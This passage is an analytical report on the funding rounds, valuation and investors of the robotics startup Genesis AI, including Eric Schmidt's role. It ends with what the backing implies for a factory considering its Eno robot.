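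Marchandon and Lo Nostro say the round matched the record first round of Mistral, Gervet's former employer. The comparison seems to confuse dollars with euros. Mistral raised €105 million in 2023, while Genesis AI's $105 million was worth about €91 million at the exchange rate in their article.

Leprince-Ringuet understood that the money came in several instalments and combined equity, convertible bonds and debt. With equity, investors buy shares, and the company doesn't have to repay them. A convertible bond is a loan that can turn into shares, usually at the next funding round and often at a discount. With a 20% discount, for example, a $10 million bond becomes shares worth $12.5 million at the price other investors pay in that round. The company must repay ordinary debt with interest, even if it does badly.

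Genesis AI has not published how much of its first round was ordinary debt. If much of it was, the $605 million total overstates the money the company can keep.

Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Raises $105 Million Seed From US, China VCs* (2025) called Genesis AI's joint American and Chinese backing "a rarity in an industry split along geopolitical lines". The Chinese investor is HSG, which was Sequoia China until it separated from the American firm Sequoia Capital. Another backer, Bpifrance, is a French public bank, so the company had money from American and Chinese investors and the French state from the start.

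HSG and Bpifrance both invested again in November, when Genesis AI was already prioritizing the United States. Genesis AI has not said publicly whether HSG has voting rights or can see technical information, which an American customer in a sensitive industry might ask about.

### The $500 million round

The valuation for the second round seems to have been settled months before the announcement. In July The Next Web described talks at about $3 billion before the new investment. According to EconoTimes, the $3.5 billion valuation announced on 17 November includes the $500 million raised, which implies the same $3 billion. Premji Invest, the investment firm of the Indian technology billionaire Azim Premji, was already the likely lead investor in July.

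If all the money bought new shares, the investors received

$$\frac{\$500\ \text{million}}{\$3{,}500\ \text{million}} \approx 14.3\%$$

of the company, or about one seventh. Someone who had owned 1% before the round and bought nothing more would own about 0.86% afterwards.

The true share could be smaller if some of the total was debt. With $100 million of debt, for instance, the investors would have bought only 11.4%. Some of the money might also have gone to existing shareholders for their shares. The new investors could then still own a seventh of the company, but Genesis AI would have less than $500 million to spend. The Next Web noted in July that this split was undisclosed. The November reports don't give one either, but they describe the company as having raised the full $500 million, which suggests that most or all of it was new capital.

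The $3.5 billion valuation may also be more than anyone would pay for the whole company. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which let them recover their money before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If the November investors have this right and another company buys Genesis AI for $1 billion, they could take back $500 million, half the price, despite owning a seventh of the shares. This protection makes them willing to pay more per share than a buyer of ordinary shares would. Genesis AI has not published these terms either.

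Genesis AI's $3.5 billion valuation is modest compared with those of its larger competitors. Skild AI's $14 billion valuation in January was 140 times its annual revenue rate in September. At that ratio, Genesis AI would need $25 million of revenue a year to justify its valuation. If it sold robots outright at $60,000 each, roughly the price estimated for Neura's, it would need to sell a little over 400 a year. Eno was still in trials in November, so the investors are paying for sales they expect in 2027 and later.

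### The chip makers and other industrial investors

Some companies in the second round have commercial reasons to invest besides the value of the shares. Genesis AI uses Nvidia's chips, as Marchandon and Sterling report, so some of Nvidia's investment may return to it as chip sales. If Eno sells well, Nvidia gains as both a supplier and a shareholder.

Yuan has also backed a competitor, as has Nvidia, which also owns shares in Skild AI and Generalist. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026) lists him among those who invested in Generalist in June, five months before the Genesis AI round. These investors evidently expect robot models to become a big business, but it is much less clear that they expect Genesis AI to have the best one.

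AMD competes with Nvidia in AI chips, and Samsung and Ericsson make electronics and network equipment. Any of the three might one day supply Genesis AI or use its robots, and a venture stake is a fairly cheap way to follow the technology. None has announced an order for Eno or a licence for GENE. LG, whose American operations are supposed to test Eno, is not among the named investors.

### Schmidt's investment

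News coverage has given Schmidt more prominence than his known part in the financing justifies. In June, Marchandon and Lo Nostro introduced Genesis AI as a startup "backed by former Google CEO Eric Schmidt", and in November, Marchandon and Sterling listed him first among its backers, ahead of the three firms that led the round. Lead investors normally negotiate the price and invest the most. Schmidt did not lead either round, and Dina calls him an angel investor, someone who invests their own money in a young company.

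Schmidt's stake is therefore probably small, though outsiders can't calculate it. Each $10 million invested in November would have bought about 0.3% of the company. Any shares he bought in 2025 would have cost much less, but without the valuation at that time, outsiders can't tell how many he has. He may also have put little or no new money into the second round, since the reports name him as a backer without giving an amount.

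Genesis AI describes Schmidt only as an investor. Its announcements do not mention a board seat or advisory role, though he could still advise the founders informally, and his experience would be useful to them. Innovation Endeavors' biography, *Eric Schmidt*, credits him with helping to turn Google from a Silicon Valley startup into a global company, as chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and later as executive chairman and technical adviser.

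### What Schmidt has said about the company

In the press release for GENE-26.5, Schmidt said that Genesis AI was "introducing a paradigm shift in robotics" and called the launch "an important milestone". He did not mention other makers' robots.

Robotics and Automation News (2026) quotes a longer statement he made about Eno in June, in which he called the robot "a fundamentally new model for extending human capability". He cited its ability to plan, interact easily with people and work beside them. He said the breakthrough was in amplifying human expertise rather than replacing it.

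This is hard to reconcile with the company's original mission. In its 2025 launch announcement, Genesis AI wrote of "ultimately automating all physical labor", which would replace a great many workers. Eno might well amplify a laboratory scientist's expertise by doing the pipetting, but if it taped cables, it would take over the entire job of a worker who does that all day.

Neither statement explains why Schmidt chose Genesis AI over its competitors. He came closest when he called advanced robotics "one of the largest economic opportunities of the AI era", but that is a reason to invest in the industry as a whole. He cited no test results and did not mention seeing the robot work.

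### Schmidt's other robotics interests

Schmidt is a founding partner of the venture firm Innovation Endeavors, which also invests in robotics. Its website lists Gatik, a developer of self-driving trucks, among its companies. The company directory Clera also lists Third Wave Automation, which makes self-driving equipment for warehouses, and Blue River Technology, a maker of smart farm machinery that John Deere bought in 2017. Innovation Endeavors says it wants to support robotics technologies including foundation models, which is close to Genesis AI's work. But the firm is not among Genesis AI's named investors, so Schmidt seems to have invested separately.

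Schmidt may also still own shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose robot models compete with GENE. If so, those shares could easily be worth more than his stake in Genesis AI.

In November 2025 Schmidt predicted that China would take the lead in humanoid robots because of its accumulated technology and huge manufacturing base, according to CGTN's *Eric Schmidt bets on China to lead humanoid robots field* (2025). CGTN is a Chinese state broadcaster and had an interest in publicising the remark. Schmidt also said that he had ordered an R1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, but the article does not mention an investment in the company.

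Schmidt's prediction is consistent with his investment in Genesis AI. Someone who expects China to build the cheapest humanoids might sensibly back a company that hopes to beat competitors with its model and robotic hands, but Schmidt hasn't given that explanation.

### What the backing tells a buyer

For a buyer, the money matters most as evidence that Genesis AI can stay in business. The company has not published its spending, but $500 million would last just over four years at $10 million a month, or about two years at $20 million. The money would cover a three-year contract signed in early 2027 at the lower rate, but at the higher rate Genesis AI would need sales or more investment before the contract ended. The company is still in a much better position than in May, when it had announced only the first $105 million.

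The funding is also some evidence about the technology. Before investing $500 million, professional investors normally ask for information that outsiders don't get, such as test results, customer agreements and costs. Premji Invest's decision is the most informative, because the firm was not a named backer in 2025. Khosla Ventures and Eclipse already owned shares, and a higher price in the new round made those shares look more valuable. Rus and Koltun are better placed than most investors to judge a robot model, but the company has published no technical assessment by either of them.

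Even a careful investor needs a much lower chance of success than a factory does. Suppose Genesis AI will be worth $50 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Ignoring later share issues and the years of waiting, $3.5 billion is a fair price if the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{3.5}{50} = 7\%$$

So an investor could rationally pay this price while expecting the company to fail. A harness maker whose line stops at every error needs a robot that works more than 99% of the time.

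The first funding round gives good reason for caution. In December 2024 Zhou wrote that the founders' simulator ran 10 to 80 times faster than existing tools. Pratty and Leprince-Ringuet report that he then clarified that the published tests covered only three fairly simple, static scenes and did not fully support the claim. Meanwhile, a developer at Google DeepMind was calling the company "absolutely insane", as a compliment, and the founders went on to raise more than their $80 million target. Zhou deserves credit for correcting the claim in public. The investors may also have had better reasons to invest than the simulator's speed, but their investment does not show that the original claim was true.

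Investors' praise is weaker evidence than their money. It costs them nothing, it usually appears in the company's own press release, and they benefit as shareholders if customers and future investors believe it. Praise also tends to match the company's current plan. In July 2025 Kanu Gulati of Khosla Ventures called the combination of simulation and real robot data a "unique data advantage". Ten months later Genesis AI was relying mainly on recordings of people, and Vinod Khosla, the firm's founder, praised its "human-centric data engine". Both investors may have been sincere, and changing a plan is often sensible, but a buyer could not have used the first endorsement to predict which method would work.

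Schmidt's endorsement has the same weakness, and success in software does not guarantee good judgement about robots. Google bought Boston Dynamics and several other robotics companies in 2013, while he was executive chairman. Alphabet had not built a large robot business around Boston Dynamics when it agreed to sell the company to SoftBank in 2017.

The day after the November announcement, the car-industry publication Gasgoo pointed out that the robot's success rates and consistency in real customer environments still needed verification. The investors may have seen some of those figures. A factory considering a contract should ask for the same figures, and for permission to call the customers now testing Eno.
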